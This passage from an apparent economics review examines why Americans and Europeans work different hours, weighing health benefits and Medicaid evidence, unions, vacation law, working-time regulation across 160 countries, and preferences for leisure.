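where b is the benefit a person receives, B is what they would receive with no earnings, E is their earnings and k measures how fast the government withdraws the benefit. They estimate k at 1.23 for single people and 0.54 for couples. Single Americans without jobs received about $19,000 a year on average, in 2019 dollars, counting health insurance at what it cost the government. The formula then gives:

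| Earnings | Benefits kept | Total before tax |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $19,000 | $19,000 |
| $5,000 | $13,700 | $18,700 |
| $10,000 | $9,900 | $19,900 |
| $20,000 | $5,200 | $25,200 |
| $40,000 | $1,400 | $41,400 |

Someone who earns $5,000 is slightly worse off than with no job, and someone who earns $10,000 is only $900 better off. Economists call this a benefit cliff. People who face one do best by either not working or working a lot. Because the formula averages over many programs, it smooths out sharper cliffs in individual ones. For example, Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people with low incomes, can end coverage when a person's earnings pass a limit.

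Higher benefits therefore matter most to people with low pay. In the model, a 10 percent rise in benefits cuts what a single worker gains from an extra hour by about 10 percent if the worker earns $20,000 and by 4 percent at $40,000, and has no effect at $100,000.

### How the model separates the causes

Wages, taxes, benefits and the population all changed at once after 2000, so Birinci and colleagues needed a model to tell their effects apart. In it, people differ in five ways: the wage they could earn, how much they dislike each extra hour of work, the fixed cost of having a job at all, the benefits they would get without one, and their income from savings and other sources. The fixed cost includes commuting and child care, and also feelings such as the stigma of not working. A person takes a job if

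u(take-home pay + remaining benefits + other income) − cost of the hours − fixed cost ≥ u(full benefits + other income)

where u is the value a person gets from spending.

The main data come from the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey, for 1978 to 2023. It records the wages and hours of people who work and the benefits of people who don't. Birinci and colleagues estimate what a person without a job could earn from the wages of workers of similar age, education and family circumstances, adding a random amount so that the estimates vary as much as actual wages do. These estimates are about 20 percent below workers' wages for single people and 15 percent below for married people. Birinci and colleagues use the same method to estimate the benefits a worker would receive after quitting.

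They then work backward from people's choices. They set each worker's dislike of extra hours at the value that makes that worker's actual hours the best choice. The fixed cost must be low enough that people with jobs find working worthwhile, and high enough that people without jobs don't. Within those limits they draw the fixed costs at random, with a spread chosen so that employment responds to taxes as it does across countries.

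This procedure reproduces every person's hours exactly, so the close fit is not evidence for the model. The model should be judged by how it explains changes. To find the effect of health benefits, Birinci and colleagues hold them at their average for 1998 to 2019, measured as a share of potential wages. They give each person the benefits of someone at the same rank in the same group by age, education and family status. They then recompute who works and for how long, and attribute to health benefits the part of the fall in hours that disappears.

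Wages rose by roughly 20 percent on average in the 1980s and 1990s, which would add about 8 log points to hours in a model with one typical worker. In the full model, which follows groups instead of averages, wage changes slightly reduced hours because the raises went mostly to women and highly educated people.

### Why American hours fell after 2000

The table gives the results for hours per person in log points. A plus sign means that the factor increased hours.

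| | 1978–82 to the 1990s | 1998–2002 to the 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change in hours | +9.9 | −6.8 |
| Effect of changes in the population mix | +5.1 | +0.1 |
| Change left to explain | +4.8 | −6.9 |
| Potential wages | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Income from savings and other sources | −2.5 | +1.6 |
| Dislike of extra hours | +8.2 | −1.8 |
| Fixed cost of having a job | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| Taxes | −0.2 | +0.6 |
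| Health benefits | −3.7 | −6.3 |

After 2000, the population became more educated, which raised hours, and older, which lowered them by about as much. After accounting for both changes, hours fell by 6.9 log points. Health benefits alone would have lowered hours by 6.3 log points, and tax changes alone would have raised them by 0.6. Health benefits lowered hours mostly by reducing employment, accounting for 3.2 percentage points of its 4.3-point fall.

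Medicaid covered about 20 million Americans in the early 1970s and almost 100 million in the early 2020s. According to Birinci and colleagues, health benefits account for all of the long-run increase in benefits per person without a job.

Counting Medicaid at its full cost probably overstates its value to recipients, since hospitals would have treated some of them without payment anyway. Birinci and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Finkelstein, Hendren and Luttmer, whose figures imply that a dollar of Medicaid spending is worth about 46 cents to recipients in Oregon. When Birinci and colleagues value health benefits at half their cost, the effect on hours shrinks from 6.3 to 4.5 log points, which is still about two thirds of the fall.

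The contributions in the table add up to a fall of only 3.1 log points, less than half of the 6.9. They don't have to add up to 6.9, because each comes from changing one thing at a time and the table omits benefits other than health insurance. So it would be wrong to conclude that health benefits explain nine tenths of the fall and everything else explains the rest.

Comparing 24 groups of Americans gives some support for the role of health benefits. Hours fell by 14.0 log points among people who didn't finish high school, and the model attributes 13.8 of that to health benefits. Among people with more than a high school education, hours fell by 6.2 log points, of which the model attributes 2.1 to health benefits. Across all the groups, the predicted effect of health benefits explains about 40 percent of the variation in how much hours changed. Health benefits also grew between 1978 and 1998,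 but the same comparison for those years explains only 5 percent of the variation, and the model predicts the right direction of change in barely a third of the groups. Birinci and colleagues attribute this to other changes during the same period. Other changes could also have affected the results after 2000, since anything that reduced hours most among less educated workers would have produced a similar pattern.

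Other economists have studied competition from imports and the spread of industrial robots as possible causes. The model includes these only through their effect on wages. It has no unemployment, so it counts workers who can't find another job after a factory closes as having chosen not to work.

The model may overstate the effect of benefits for two more reasons. The estimate of what workers would get if they quit doesn't take their health into account, so it can assign a healthy worker the benefits of someone too ill to work. The model also attributes a fall of 10.5 log points in single men's hours to health benefits, although few adults without children or disabilities could get public insurance before 2014, when a major expansion of Medicaid took effect.

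### What happened when people gained or lost Medicaid

Tennessee provides the most studied test. In 1994 the state opened its Medicaid program, TennCare, to people of any income who had no insurance or whom insurers had turned down. People who earned more paid higher premiums but kept their coverage. In 2005 the state ended the expansion because it was short of money. About 170,000 people, or 4 percent of the state's adults under 65, lost their coverage within a few months.

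Garthwaite, Gross and Notowidigdo (2013), in *Public Health Insurance, Labor Supply, and Employment Lock*, tested whether people work less when they can get insurance without a job. When Tennessee cut public health coverage, adults without children lost the most. The paper compares them with other adults in Tennessee, and both groups with their counterparts in other Southern states. By this comparison, public coverage among adults without children fell by 7.3 percentage points and their employment rose by 4.6 points, which implies that about 63 percent of those who lost coverage took jobs.

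The details fit this explanation. Around 90 percent of the rise in employment was in jobs with employer health insurance, and the rise was concentrated among people aged 40 to 64, who tend to have higher medical costs. Google searches for "job openings" in Tennessee also jumped when the cuts began.

But the employment estimate came from one survey, conducted each March, with only about 800 to 1,200 suitable respondents in Tennessee a year. Ham and Ueda (2017), in *The Perils of Relying Solely on the March CPS*, applied the same method to all twelve months of the survey and to another survey with about 3 million records, and found much smaller and sometimes negative effects. The published version, *The Employment Impact of the Provision of Public Health Insurance* (2021), reported that comparable estimates have wide margins of error and can vary greatly with the data used. Adjusting for an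 earlier disruption to TennCare in 2002 reduced the differences between data sets.

*The Effect of Disenrollment from Medicaid on Employment, Insurance Coverage, Health* (DeLeire 2018) used repeated survey interviews with the same people from 2004 to 2006. Medicaid coverage in Tennessee fell by more than 5 percentage points and the share of adults without insurance rose by almost as much, but employment did not rise.

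All of these studies had to infer the effect from changes in the wider population. Arenberg and Stripling, in *Chronicling the Loss of Public Health Insurance*, instead identified the people who lost eligibility in Medicaid's own records and linked them to census surveys. The share of them with a job was 47 percent in the first half of 2005 and 46 percent in the second half of 2007. Their employment rose by 0.6 percentage points relative to other Tennesseans (95 percent confidence interval −1.6 to 2.8). About 30,000 of the 177,000 regained Medicaid by another route, but leaving out people who quickly re-enrolled raises the estimate only to 1.7 points, still not statistically different from zero.

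People who already had jobs did become 3.1 percentage points more likely to work 40 hours a week, probably because employers mostly offered insurance to full-time staff. So some people worked more to get insurance, but by increasing their hours rather than by starting work.

Oregon offers cleaner evidence because it used a lottery to decide which low-income adults on a waiting list could apply for Medicaid. Employment was 1.6 percentage points lower among those who gained coverage because of the lottery, a difference that chance could easily have produced. In Wisconsin, Dague, DeLeire and Leininger studied a freeze on enrollment in a public program for low-income adults without children. Their 2017 study, which Arenberg and Stripling cite, found that enrollment reduced employment by 5.2 points.

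The table compares these estimates with the results of Birinci and colleagues' model when adults without children lose their health benefits.

| | How much Medicaid lowers employment (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Oregon lottery | 1.6 (95% interval −1.2 to 4.4) |
| Wisconsin enrollment freeze | 5.2 |
| Tennessee, linked records | 0.6 (95% interval −1.6 to 2.8) |
| Tennessee, March survey | 63 |
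| Model, married adults without children | 8 |
| Model, single adults without children | 32 |

Birinci and colleagues note that their figures are well below the estimate of 63 for Tennessee. But that estimate has not held up in better data, and their figures are well above every other estimate in the table.

The share of all Americans on Medicaid rose by about 20 percentage points over forty years. If the share of working-age adults on Medicaid had risen by that much after 2000 alone, which is a generous assumption, a rough calculation from the Oregon estimate would imply a 0.3-point fall in employment, and one from the Wisconsin estimate a 1-point fall. In the model, health benefits reduce employment by 3.2 points.

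This calculation could miss some of the effect. The Oregon lottery was open only to people with incomes below the poverty line, so its results tell us little about people with better jobs who might quit to qualify. People may also take years to adjust, but when Arenberg and Stripling extended their data to 2019, they still found a rise of only 1 point among those who had lost coverage, again not statistically different from zero. Medicaid probably reduced American employment, but perhaps by a third or less of what the model implies.

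### Insurance that comes with a job

The American link between jobs and health insurance might also explain part of the original gap. In Europe, people have health coverage whether or not they work. Most working-age Americans get theirs from an employer, and employers usually offer it only to full-time staff. *Why Do Americans Work So Much More than Europeans?* (Feng and Zhao, 2014), a draft marked as very preliminary, models people choosing between full-time work, part-time work and no job while facing unpredictable medical bills. A full-time job may come with insurance, which is worth more than its price to people who fear a large bill and can't buy good coverage on their own. The government also exempts the premiums from tax.

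When Feng and Zhao replaced employer health insurance with universal public insurance in their model, hours fell by 19 percent, about two thirds of the gap between the United States and the four largest European economies. Most of the people who cut back were in low-paid work they had been doing mainly for the insurance. Labor adjusted for productivity therefore fell by only 5 percent, and output per person by 6 percent.

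This explanation would help account for both the opening and the narrowing of the gap. Rising medical costs would have made a job with insurance more valuable, and the growth of Medicaid would later have made it less necessary. The longer hours in Tennessee after 2005 fit it too, as do studies, cited by Feng and Zhao, that find married women are 6 to 20 points less likely to be in the labor force if they can get insurance through their husbands' jobs. (Couples may of course choose their jobs together, which makes those studies hard to interpret.)

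But two thirds is too high, because the model leaves out vacations, and Europeans' shorter working year accounts for a third to a half of the gap. The model also relies on many people stopping work once they can get insurance elsewhere, and the Oregon lottery and the linked records from Tennessee show that few do.

### Pensions and early retirement

A public pension is also a benefit for people without jobs, and it can discourage work in the same way. Suppose a 60-year-old can retire on $20,000 a year or keep working for $32,000 after tax. If delaying retirement by a year doesn't increase later payments, that year of work adds only $12,000 to their income. If later payments rise enough to make up for the missed year, the pension doesn't discourage work. How strongly a pension discourages work therefore depends on both its size and this adjustment.

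Health insurance also affects when Americans retire. They qualify for Medicare, the public program for older people, at 65, so those who retire earlier need another source of coverage. Some employers continue to insure their retired workers. Feng and Zhao cite a 1997 study by Rust and Phelan, which found that this coverage can reduce the probability of full-time work near retirement by up to 16 percent.

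Pensions probably explain part of the gap's size, through the low rates of work among older people in France and Italy. They don't explain well why the gap narrowed, because it also narrowed among people under 55.

### Why employment rose in other countries

The gap narrowed both because of the American decline and because employment rose nearly everywhere else. Birinci and colleagues applied their model to Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom for the years since about 2000. They left out health insurance because people in these countries keep it whether or not they work. They had no comparable data on individuals abroad for earlier decades, so they couldn't use the model to test whether benefits explain the fall in European hours from the 1970s.

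They found no single cause as prominent as health benefits in the United States:

- Higher potential wages raised hours in every country except Germany.
- Work became less costly to people, through a weaker dislike of extra hours or a lower fixed cost of having a job, in every country except Germany and Italy.
- Tax changes made little difference except in Sweden.
- Changes in benefits raised hours in Germany, Italy and Sweden but lowered them in France, Spain and the United Kingdom.

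In Italy and Spain, changes in the population mix also mattered. Once Birinci and colleagues adjusted for them, Italian hours fell slightly.

A lower burden of work is a weak explanation, because the model's estimate of it comes from the same hours it is meant to explain. If more people work than wages, taxes and benefits would predict, the model counts the difference as work becoming less unpleasant or easier to combine with the rest of life. The change could be real, since jobs have become less physically tiring and attitudes toward working mothers have shifted in many countries. But the model can't separate these causes from each other or from anything else it leaves out.

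Simple comparisons between countries give some support to the idea that benefits reduce work, at least when they are paid in cash. Excluding pensions, a rise of 5 percentage points in cash benefits relative to labor income goes with about 4 percent fewer hours per person, and the relationship holds when Birinci and colleagues follow the same countries over time. The link is weaker for total benefits, which include health care and education, and over time it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. We would expect this difference if benefits discourage work mainly when people lose them by taking a job. But a recession could also produce the correlation between cash benefits and hours, because it reduces employment and increases benefit payments at the same time.

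Even if benefits reduce employment, changes in benefits can't be the main reason it rose abroad. Employment rose in France, Spain and the United Kingdom even though benefits grew relative to wages in all three.

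## Unions, collective agreements and working-time law

Taxes and benefits explain little of the difference in vacation time, which is the largest part of the gap in hours between the United States and France or Germany. Few Europeans decide how much vacation they get, because the law sets a minimum and unions and employers usually agree on more. Alesina and colleagues conclude that working-time law and union policies from the 1970s to the 1990s are the main reason Europeans work less than Americans.

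A collective agreement is a contract between a union and one or more employers that sets pay and hours. Bargaining coverage is the share of employees whose pay and hours such an agreement sets, whether or not they belong to the union. In the data that Alesina and colleagues used, about 10 percent of French employees belonged to a union, but agreements covered 95 percent.

### "Work less, work all"

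In France, a 1936 law set the standard week at 40 hours. For two decades after the Second World War, French unions were fairly weak and mostly sought better working conditions, but from the mid-1960s they turned to shorter hours. The standard week fell to 39 hours in the early 1980s, when a new socialist government also lengthened vacations and made overtime harder to use, and to 35 hours in 2000. In Italy, a wave of strikes in the autumn of 1969 strengthened the unions, which then won shorter hours in successive agreements for fifteen years.

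In Germany, annual hours fell from 2,315 in 1950 to about 1,750 in 1975 while productivity grew quickly. Unemployment rose sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and German unions adopted a policy of "work less, work all". They reasoned that if there is only so much work, shorter hours leave jobs for more people. They backed the policy with more than 11 million days of strikes in the ten years after 1975.

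A union in a shrinking industry faces a nearly fixed amount of work, although most economists reject the idea that a whole economy does. If a steel mill needs 10 percent less labor, it can lay off a tenth of its workers or shorten everyone's week by a tenth. A union that wants to keep its members will prefer the shorter week.

The unions also insisted that weekly pay should not fall. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 36 at the same weekly pay raises the hourly wage by 11 percent, which gives employers a reason to use fewer workers. Alesina and colleagues cite studies by Jennifer Hunt, who found that cuts in standard hours in Germany and France reduced actual hours about one for one, with no offsetting rise in overtime. Employment fell in the industries that adopted work sharing. The policy would then have reduced total hours both by shortening the week and by lowering employment.

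Work sharing can't fully explain the fall in European hours, which began in the 1960s, when unemployment there was very low. Olivier Blanchard raised this point in a discussion of the paper by Alesina and colleagues, who also consider other motives. Union members were getting richer and may have wanted more time off, or unions may have found it easier to ask for shorter hours at the same pay than for a large raise during inflation. If unions were mainly passing on what their members wanted, the underlying cause is the members' preferences.

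### The same shock with and without unions

Europe also had unions in the 1960s, when Europeans worked as much as Americans, so Alesina and colleagues have to explain why unions mattered more after 1970. In their model, unions matter more because some industries decline while others grow.

Each firm produces A × (n × l^γ)^α, where A is its productivity, n the number of workers and l the hours each one works. Both γ and α are below 1, so each extra hour or worker adds less output than the one before. In this model α is also the labor share, the part of income paid to workers. A worker who earns Y has well-being Y^σ + v(1 − l), where 1 − l is time off and v is the value of time off. Because σ is below 1, extra pay matters less to higher earners.

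Without unions, workers move between industries until pay is the same everywhere. With unions, each union chooses pay and hours, and the employer then decides how many people to employ. The union picks the best combination for its members that still leads the employer to keep all of them. Hours in each industry are then proportional to A^k, where

k = σ / (1 − αγσ)

Suppose α is 2/3, γ is 3/4 and σ is 1/2, so k is 2/3. Productivity then rises by 20 percent in half the industries and falls by 20 percent in the other half.

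| | Without unions | With unions |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in growing industries | +54% | no change |
| Workers in shrinking industries | −54% | no change |
| Hours per worker in growing industries | +2.5% | +12.9% |
| Hours per worker in shrinking industries | +2.5% | −13.8% |
| Average hours per worker | +2.5% | −0.5% |

In this example, more than half of the workers in shrinking industries move to more productive ones if there are no unions. Wages rise throughout the economy, and people work longer because the substitution effect is stronger than the income effect. With unions, nobody moves. Hours rise in the growing industries but fall by more in the shrinking ones, so average hours fall. This last result requires σ(1 + αγ) to be below 1, and here it is 0.75.

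The model gets the direction of the changes in America and Europe right but understates their size. A large shock produces a difference of only 3 percent between the two economies, while the French work 29 percent less per person than Americans. Richard Rogerson made a similar objection in his published comment on Alesina and colleagues, who never measured how large the effect would be. He also pointed out that the model with unions predicts steady employment in each industry and longer hours in the growing ones. In continental Europe, employment fell in manufacturing and rose in services, and hours per worker fell in both.

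Unions have a much larger effect in the model, even without a shock. When all the workers in a firm work less, each hour becomes more valuable and hourly pay rises, so a union gains from restricting hours as a cartel gains from restricting supply. Hours with unions are α^(1/(1 − αγσ)) times as long as hours without them, or 42 percent shorter in this example. Ljungqvist objected that this works only if firms' capital is fixed. If firms can reduce their machines when workers reduce their hours, an hour of work is no more valuable than before, and the union gains nothing. In the formula, this is the case where α is 1 and hours are the same with and without unions. So a union may well gain from shorter hours for a few years, but probably not for thirty.

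### Vacations by law and by agreement

The evidence on vacations is more direct. The United States has no legal minimum. In most of Europe the law requires at least four weeks, and agreements often add more. Alesina and colleagues give these figures for 2003, in working days of paid vacation, excluding public holidays:

| | Legal minimum | Average in collective agreements |
|---|---|---|
| France | 25 | 25 |
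| Germany | 20 | 29.1 |
| Italy | 20 | 28 |
| Netherlands | 20 | 31.3 |
| United Kingdom | 20 | 24.5 |
| Denmark | 25 | 30 |
| Finland | 20 | 25 |
| Norway | 21 | 25 |
| Sweden | 25 | 33 |
| United States | 0 | no figure |

Alesina and colleagues calculate that legally required time off accounts for 80 percent of the gap in weeks worked between the United States and Germany, France and Italy, and for 30 percent of the total gap in hours. The legal minimum is four weeks in Germany and Italy and five in France, and people with jobs in these countries work 5.2 to 5.6 fewer weeks a year than Americans. The minimum therefore averages about 80 percent of the gap in weeks. Since weeks make up 29 to 44 percent of the total gap, the minimum accounts for about 30 percent of the total.

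This accounting assumes that Europeans would get no vacation without a law. Americans get about 7.5 days without one. If Europeans would too, the law adds only 12.5 days in Germany and Italy and 17.5 in France, which is about half of the gap in weeks and a fifth of the total gap. But collective agreements add days beyond the legal minimum. If every German and Italian received the agreed number of days, law and agreements together would account for about three quarters of the gap in weeks, even after subtracting the 7.5 days.

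The law probably matters most in France, where the legal minimum and the average agreement are the same. In Germany and the Netherlands, agreements provide nine to eleven days more than the law requires, so a higher legal minimum would change little for the workers they cover.

### Testing unions against taxes

The effects of taxes and unions on working hours are hard to separate because countries with higher tax rates also tend to have higher bargaining coverage. Across fourteen rich countries, the correlation is 0.72. When each is considered alone, an extra percentage point of tax is associated with 7.7 fewer hours a year per person, and an extra point of coverage with 3.7 fewer. When Alesina and colleagues include both, the figures drop to 3.6 and 2.6, and neither is statistically different from zero. They acknowledge that they can learn little about either from this result.

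They followed up to eighteen countries from 1960 to 1995, allowing for permanent differences between countries and changes common to all. The table shows how many annual hours per person are associated with each factor as they add more factors to the comparison.

| | Taxes only | Adding union membership | Adding job protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more percentage point of tax | −1.9 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
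| Ten more percentage points of union membership | | −27 | −38 |
| One more point on a 0-to-2 scale of job protection | | | −244 |

The tax effect becomes too small to distinguish from zero, while the effects of union membership and job protection remain clear. Two weaknesses in the data could have distorted this comparison. Alesina and colleagues had no yearly figures on how many workers collective agreements covered, so they used union membership, which badly understates coverage in France. They also had data over time for only one of the three tax measures they had tried, the one that fits hours least well.

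American states share a national government but differ in income taxes and union strength, which allows another comparison. In a 2001 survey of 4,941 heads of household with full-time jobs, union members had 0.8 weeks more vacation than non-members of similar age, pay and education. Each extra percentage point on a state's top income tax rate was associated with about 0.04 weeks less vacation. A higher tax rate should instead increase vacation, because workers lose less take-home pay when they take time off.

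Union coverage has a modest effect on vacation time. If it causes the extra 0.8 weeks, raising American coverage by 60 percentage points, to the level of Germany or France in those years, would add about half a week of vacation. That is about an eighth of the gap in vacations and holidays between American and German full-time employees. This estimate leaves out what unions achieve through national law, which could be the larger part of their effect in Europe.

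### Did unions change enough?

Unions can explain why hours fell only if something about them or their circumstances changed. Rogerson looked at the same data and found that union strength barely changed. In the eleven countries with figures, average coverage was 73 percent in 1960, 72 percent in 1980 and 69 percent in 1995, while hours per person fell by 18 percent. Union membership was lower in 1995 than in 1960 in ten of nineteen countries. In both 1970 and 1990, average membership in Belgium, France, Germany and Italy was about the same as in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

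Job protection became stricter relative to the English-speaking countries, but nearly all of that change came before 1975, and the gap in hours kept widening at a steady rate for another twenty years.

Rogerson also asked how much of the result in the table comes from unions and job protection. Permanent differences between countries and changes common to all countries alone explain 81 percent of the variation in hours. Adding taxes, unions and job protection raises this to 93 percent. So the comparison doesn't identify the causes of most of the variation.

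The objection is strong against the claim that hours fell because unions became more powerful, but weaker against the idea that existing unions reacted to new circumstances, which could happen without any change in membership. Membership figures also don't show what unions bargain for, and French unions changed their demands considerably in the 1960s and 1970s. But explaining the fall in hours by the unions' reaction requires a shock with large effects, and the model doesn't produce one.

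The decline of unions may have helped narrow the gap later. Alesina and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Genre, Gómez-Salvador and Lamo, who attributed rising employment among European women partly to declining unionization. This fits, since the gap narrowed through employment. Hours per worker did not recover as unions declined, perhaps because governments and employers rarely take back vacation days once people have them.

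### Hours rules in 160 countries

The studies cited so far compare at most two dozen rich countries. In *Global Working Hours*, Gethin and Saez (2025) assembled labor force surveys from 160 countries with 97 percent of the world's population, including more than 20 years of data for 86 of them. They relate taxes to the hours of people aged 20 to 59, so that schooling and pensions don't distort the comparison, and they include people without jobs.

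They find that people in this group work much less in countries with high taxes on labor. Some of this could come from how governments spend the revenue, so they also account for government transfers. The link between taxes and hours weakens but remains, which they take as evidence that individual responses to taxes and benefits aren't the only cause. When they account for working-time rules and the share of workers in formal jobs, the link disappears.

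Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work*, argue that high-tax countries work less mainly because they also regulate hours more strictly and have more formal jobs, meaning jobs with a contract and legal protections. The regulations include rules on overtime pay, mandatory leave, maximum weekly hours and weekend work, according to *What the world's largest study of work hours reveals*, an article in the HR trade magazine HCAMag. Governments can most easily tax the jobs that employers register, and inspectors and courts can enforce limits on hours in those same jobs.

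The NBER's *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025), a summary of the paper, reports that people in countries with the strictest working-time rules, such as France, work about 20 percent fewer hours than people in countries with none. Going from no formal jobs to only formal jobs is associated with a drop in hours of close to 50 percent, and each additional 1 percent of GDP in social spending is associated with a drop of 2 to 3 percent.

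Only part of this applies to the gap between Europe and the United States. Most jobs are formal in both places, so the largest of these effects can explain little of the gap. Rules could matter more. If France had the strictest rules and the United States had none, the estimated 20 percent difference would cover about two thirds of the gap between them. But the United States does have some rules, and the estimate comes from countries at every income level. We also cannot add the effects together, because countries with strict rules tend to spend more on social programs.

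### Can the comparison separate taxes from rules?

Few countries combine high taxes with loose labor rules, or low taxes with strict ones, so it is hard to separate the effects of taxes from those of unions and regulation by comparing countries. When two causes move together, small differences in data can change which one appears to matter. This may be why Ohanian and colleagues found that taxes mattered more than unions and job protection, while Alesina and colleagues found the reverse.

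Gethin and Saez cover 160 countries, which gives them many more combinations of taxes and rules than earlier studies had. But poor countries provide much of this variety, and they may respond to taxes and rules differently from rich ones. The evidence on changes over time is also less settled than the comparison between countries. The 2025 abstract reports that taxes and hours moved in opposite directions within countries, while Gethin's abstract for a later version mentions only that the two are negatively correlated.

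Even with perfect data, the effects of working-time rules and taxes would be hard to separate, because the rules may themselves be a response to taxes. Most people can't choose a 36-hour week or a sixth week of vacation on their own, since they have to work when their colleagues do. If a tax increase makes everyone want more time off, they may get it only years later, through a new law or collective agreement. *Tax Rates and Labor Supply in OECD Countries* argues for studying long periods for this reason, since institutions such as the weekend may adapt slowly to changed incentives. If so, controlling for the rules would hide part of the effect of taxes.

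Alesina and colleagues reply that unions hardly ever mentioned taxes when they demanded shorter hours, and that France introduced the 35-hour week when taxes were not rising. The first point is weak, because workers whose overtime brings in little after tax may want time off without mentioning the tax. The second is better evidence, although a slow response to earlier tax increases could produce the same timing.

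Studying changes in the rules avoids some of these problems. Gomes (2026), in *Shorter Hours, Lower Output*, examined more than 250 legal reductions in normal working hours over the past century and found that actual hours fell when the laws took effect. The laws therefore caused at least part of the decline. This doesn't establish how much of the gap between countries they explain, because countries also differ in taxes, vacations and employment.

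### How hours are set today

In Germany, the Working Time Act of 1994 limits work to eight hours a day, or ten if the average over about six months stays at eight. Because Saturday counts as a working day, the legal maximum is 48 hours a week. Most full-time employees work much less than that because unions and employers negotiate a shorter standard week for an industry or a single company. Agreed weekly hours averaged 38.5 in western Germany and 39.1 in eastern Germany in 2024. Employee representatives can negotiate further arrangements in each workplace. In 2018 the metalworkers' union IG Metall won members the right to cut their week to 28 hours temporarily and then return to full-time work.

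Collective agreements now cover fewer German workers. Alesina and colleagues put coverage at more than 80 percent, while *Collective bargaining coverage rates in Member States with a national minimum wage*, from the EU research agency Eurofound, gives 49 percent for 2024. Hours per worker kept falling as coverage fell, although they should have risen if agreements were holding them down. Part-time work can explain some of that fall in hours, so a better test is whether full-time hours rise when a firm leaves its agreement.

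*The Myth of Restrictive Working-Time Agreements* (Pyka and Rieder, 2026) uses an annual survey of German workplaces from 2008 to 2024 to test whether hours change when a workplace leaves a collective agreement. A firm that leaves faces the same taxes and national law as before, so neither can explain a change in its hours. Workplaces without an agreement had contractual weeks 2.1 percent longer in the west and 1.3 percent longer in the east than similar workplaces with one. But workplaces that left an agreement lengthened the week by only 0.3 to 0.6 percent, or 8 to 13 minutes. They also did not use noticeably more Saturday or Sunday work.

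Most of the difference between covered and uncovered workplaces therefore comes from the kinds of firm that sign agreements. Because the firms that left chose to do so, even the small increase may not be entirely due to leaving. An earlier study by Kölling and Lehmann found a larger increase for firms that left in the late 1990s, about 30 minutes a week in the west and 10 in the east.

This is good evidence that German agreements no longer hold the full-time week far below what employers would choose. But the system of agreements as a whole could still have a large effect, because employers without an agreement compete for workers who expect a week of about 39 hours and may copy the standard in their industry. Pyka and Rieder also measured only weekly hours, and the German gap with the United States comes more from vacations than from shorter weeks.

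In France, national law plays a larger part. WageIndicator's *Is the 40-hour work week dead* lists the French legal week of 35 hours as the shortest in the world. Hours beyond that count as overtime. Few employees belong to a union, but collective agreements covered 98 percent of employees in 2024, according to Eurofound. Coverage is this high because the government routinely extends industry agreements to employers that didn't sign them.

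Nordic unions rely more on their members. The OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage* reports that membership and coverage have fallen in most OECD countries since the 1980s. Even so, about half or more of employees in Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden belonged to a union in 2024, according to the OECD. In all of these countries except Norway, union-linked organizations pay out unemployment benefits, which gives people a reason to join. Cazes, Garnero and colleagues describe bargaining in Denmark, Norway and Sweden as strongly coordinated, meaning that smaller unions and employers largely follow the agreements of the major ones.

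In Alesina and colleagues' data, collective agreements covered more than 80 percent of Swedish employees and provided the longest vacations of any country listed. Yet Birinci and colleagues' figures show that Swedes worked 99 percent as many hours per person as Americans in the 2010s, because so many of them had jobs. Strong unions and short working years therefore need not reduce a country's total hours much.

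In the United States, federal law requires employers to pay most hourly workers one and a half times their usual wage after 40 hours a week, but it doesn't limit adults' weekly hours or require paid vacation. Individual employers make most other decisions about hours and vacation. Collective agreements covered less than 20 percent of employees in the data of Alesina and colleagues. State law affects how many workers join unions. In the same period, union membership averaged 8 percent in states with "right-to-work" laws, which bar agreements requiring employees to pay union fees, and 16 percent in other states.

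## Preferences, culture and status

If European unions won shorter hours because their members wanted them, we still need to explain why Americans didn't demand the same. One answer is that Europeans value leisure more.

### What Europeans did with their productivity growth

Blanchard (2004), in *The economic future of Europe*, argued that Europeans took part of their productivity growth as time off, while Americans took theirs as income. Between 1970 and 2000, output per hour rose by 80 log points in France and 43 in the United States. Hours per head of the whole population fell by 21 log points in France and rose by 21 in the United States. Output per head therefore rose by similar amounts, 59 log points in France and 64 in the United States. (Blanchard calls these figures percentages, but they add up only as log points.)

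Much of the American rise in hours came from growth in the working-age share of the population. Hours per working-age person rose by 7 log points in the United States and fell by 25 in France.

Blanchard thinks most of the fall in French working hours was voluntary, because it came mainly from full-time workers. Their average week shortened from 45.9 hours in 1970 to 39.5 in 1999, before the 35-hour laws took full effect. Part-time work is more often involuntary. In 2000, 20 percent of French part-timers said they couldn't find a full-time job, compared with 8 percent of American part-timers.

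He attributes about a third of the fall in European hours per worker to taxes and most of the rest to preferences. His main example is Ireland, where annual hours per worker fell from 2,140 to 1,670 between 1970 and 2000, although the economy boomed and the average tax rate rose less than in the United States.

Some of the extra free time in France was not chosen. French output per hour looks high partly because the minimum wage keeps some of the least productive people out of work. By Blanchard's figures, this raises output per hour by about 6 percent. The people kept out of work have more free time, but they might prefer a job.

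### Two meanings of "preferences"

Blanchard uses "preferences" to mean "steady income growth and a strong income effect". On this account, people everywhere can have the same taste for leisure and take more of it as they get richer. A different claim is that Europeans want more time off than Americans with the same income.

Rising incomes can explain why hours fell in Europe, but they alone can't explain the gap with the United States. In 1970, workers in the fifteen countries that later made up the European Union produced 65 percent as much per hour as Americans. If only income mattered, the richer Americans should have worked less than Europeans, but they worked about the same. By 2000, French workers produced as much per hour as Americans and worked far less. The two countries must therefore differ in something other than productivity, either people's tastes or the conditions under which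 they choose.

Economists often infer tastes from the differences in working hours that their other explanations don't account for, so the size of this residual depends heavily on those explanations. One example is Prescott's α, the value people place on time off, which we can calculate for each country from the hours and tax rates used earlier.

| How the government uses tax revenue | α, United States | α, France | Extra value the French place on time off |
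|---|---|---|---|
| Returns all of it to people | 1.79 | 1.87 | 5% |
| Wastes all of it | 2.98 | 4.57 | 53% |

The hours are the same in both rows, but changing the assumption about tax revenue turns a tiny implied difference in tastes into a huge one. Blanchard's estimate has a similar weakness. He subtracts the effect of taxes and assigns most of the remainder to preferences, but the remainder also includes the effects of vacation laws, union policies and early retirement.

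These institutions could themselves reflect what people want. Blanchard notes that the promise of a 35-hour week was popular and probably decided the French election of 1997. But he adds that people still argued about whether voters had understood that they would give up income.

### Why the gap opened when it did

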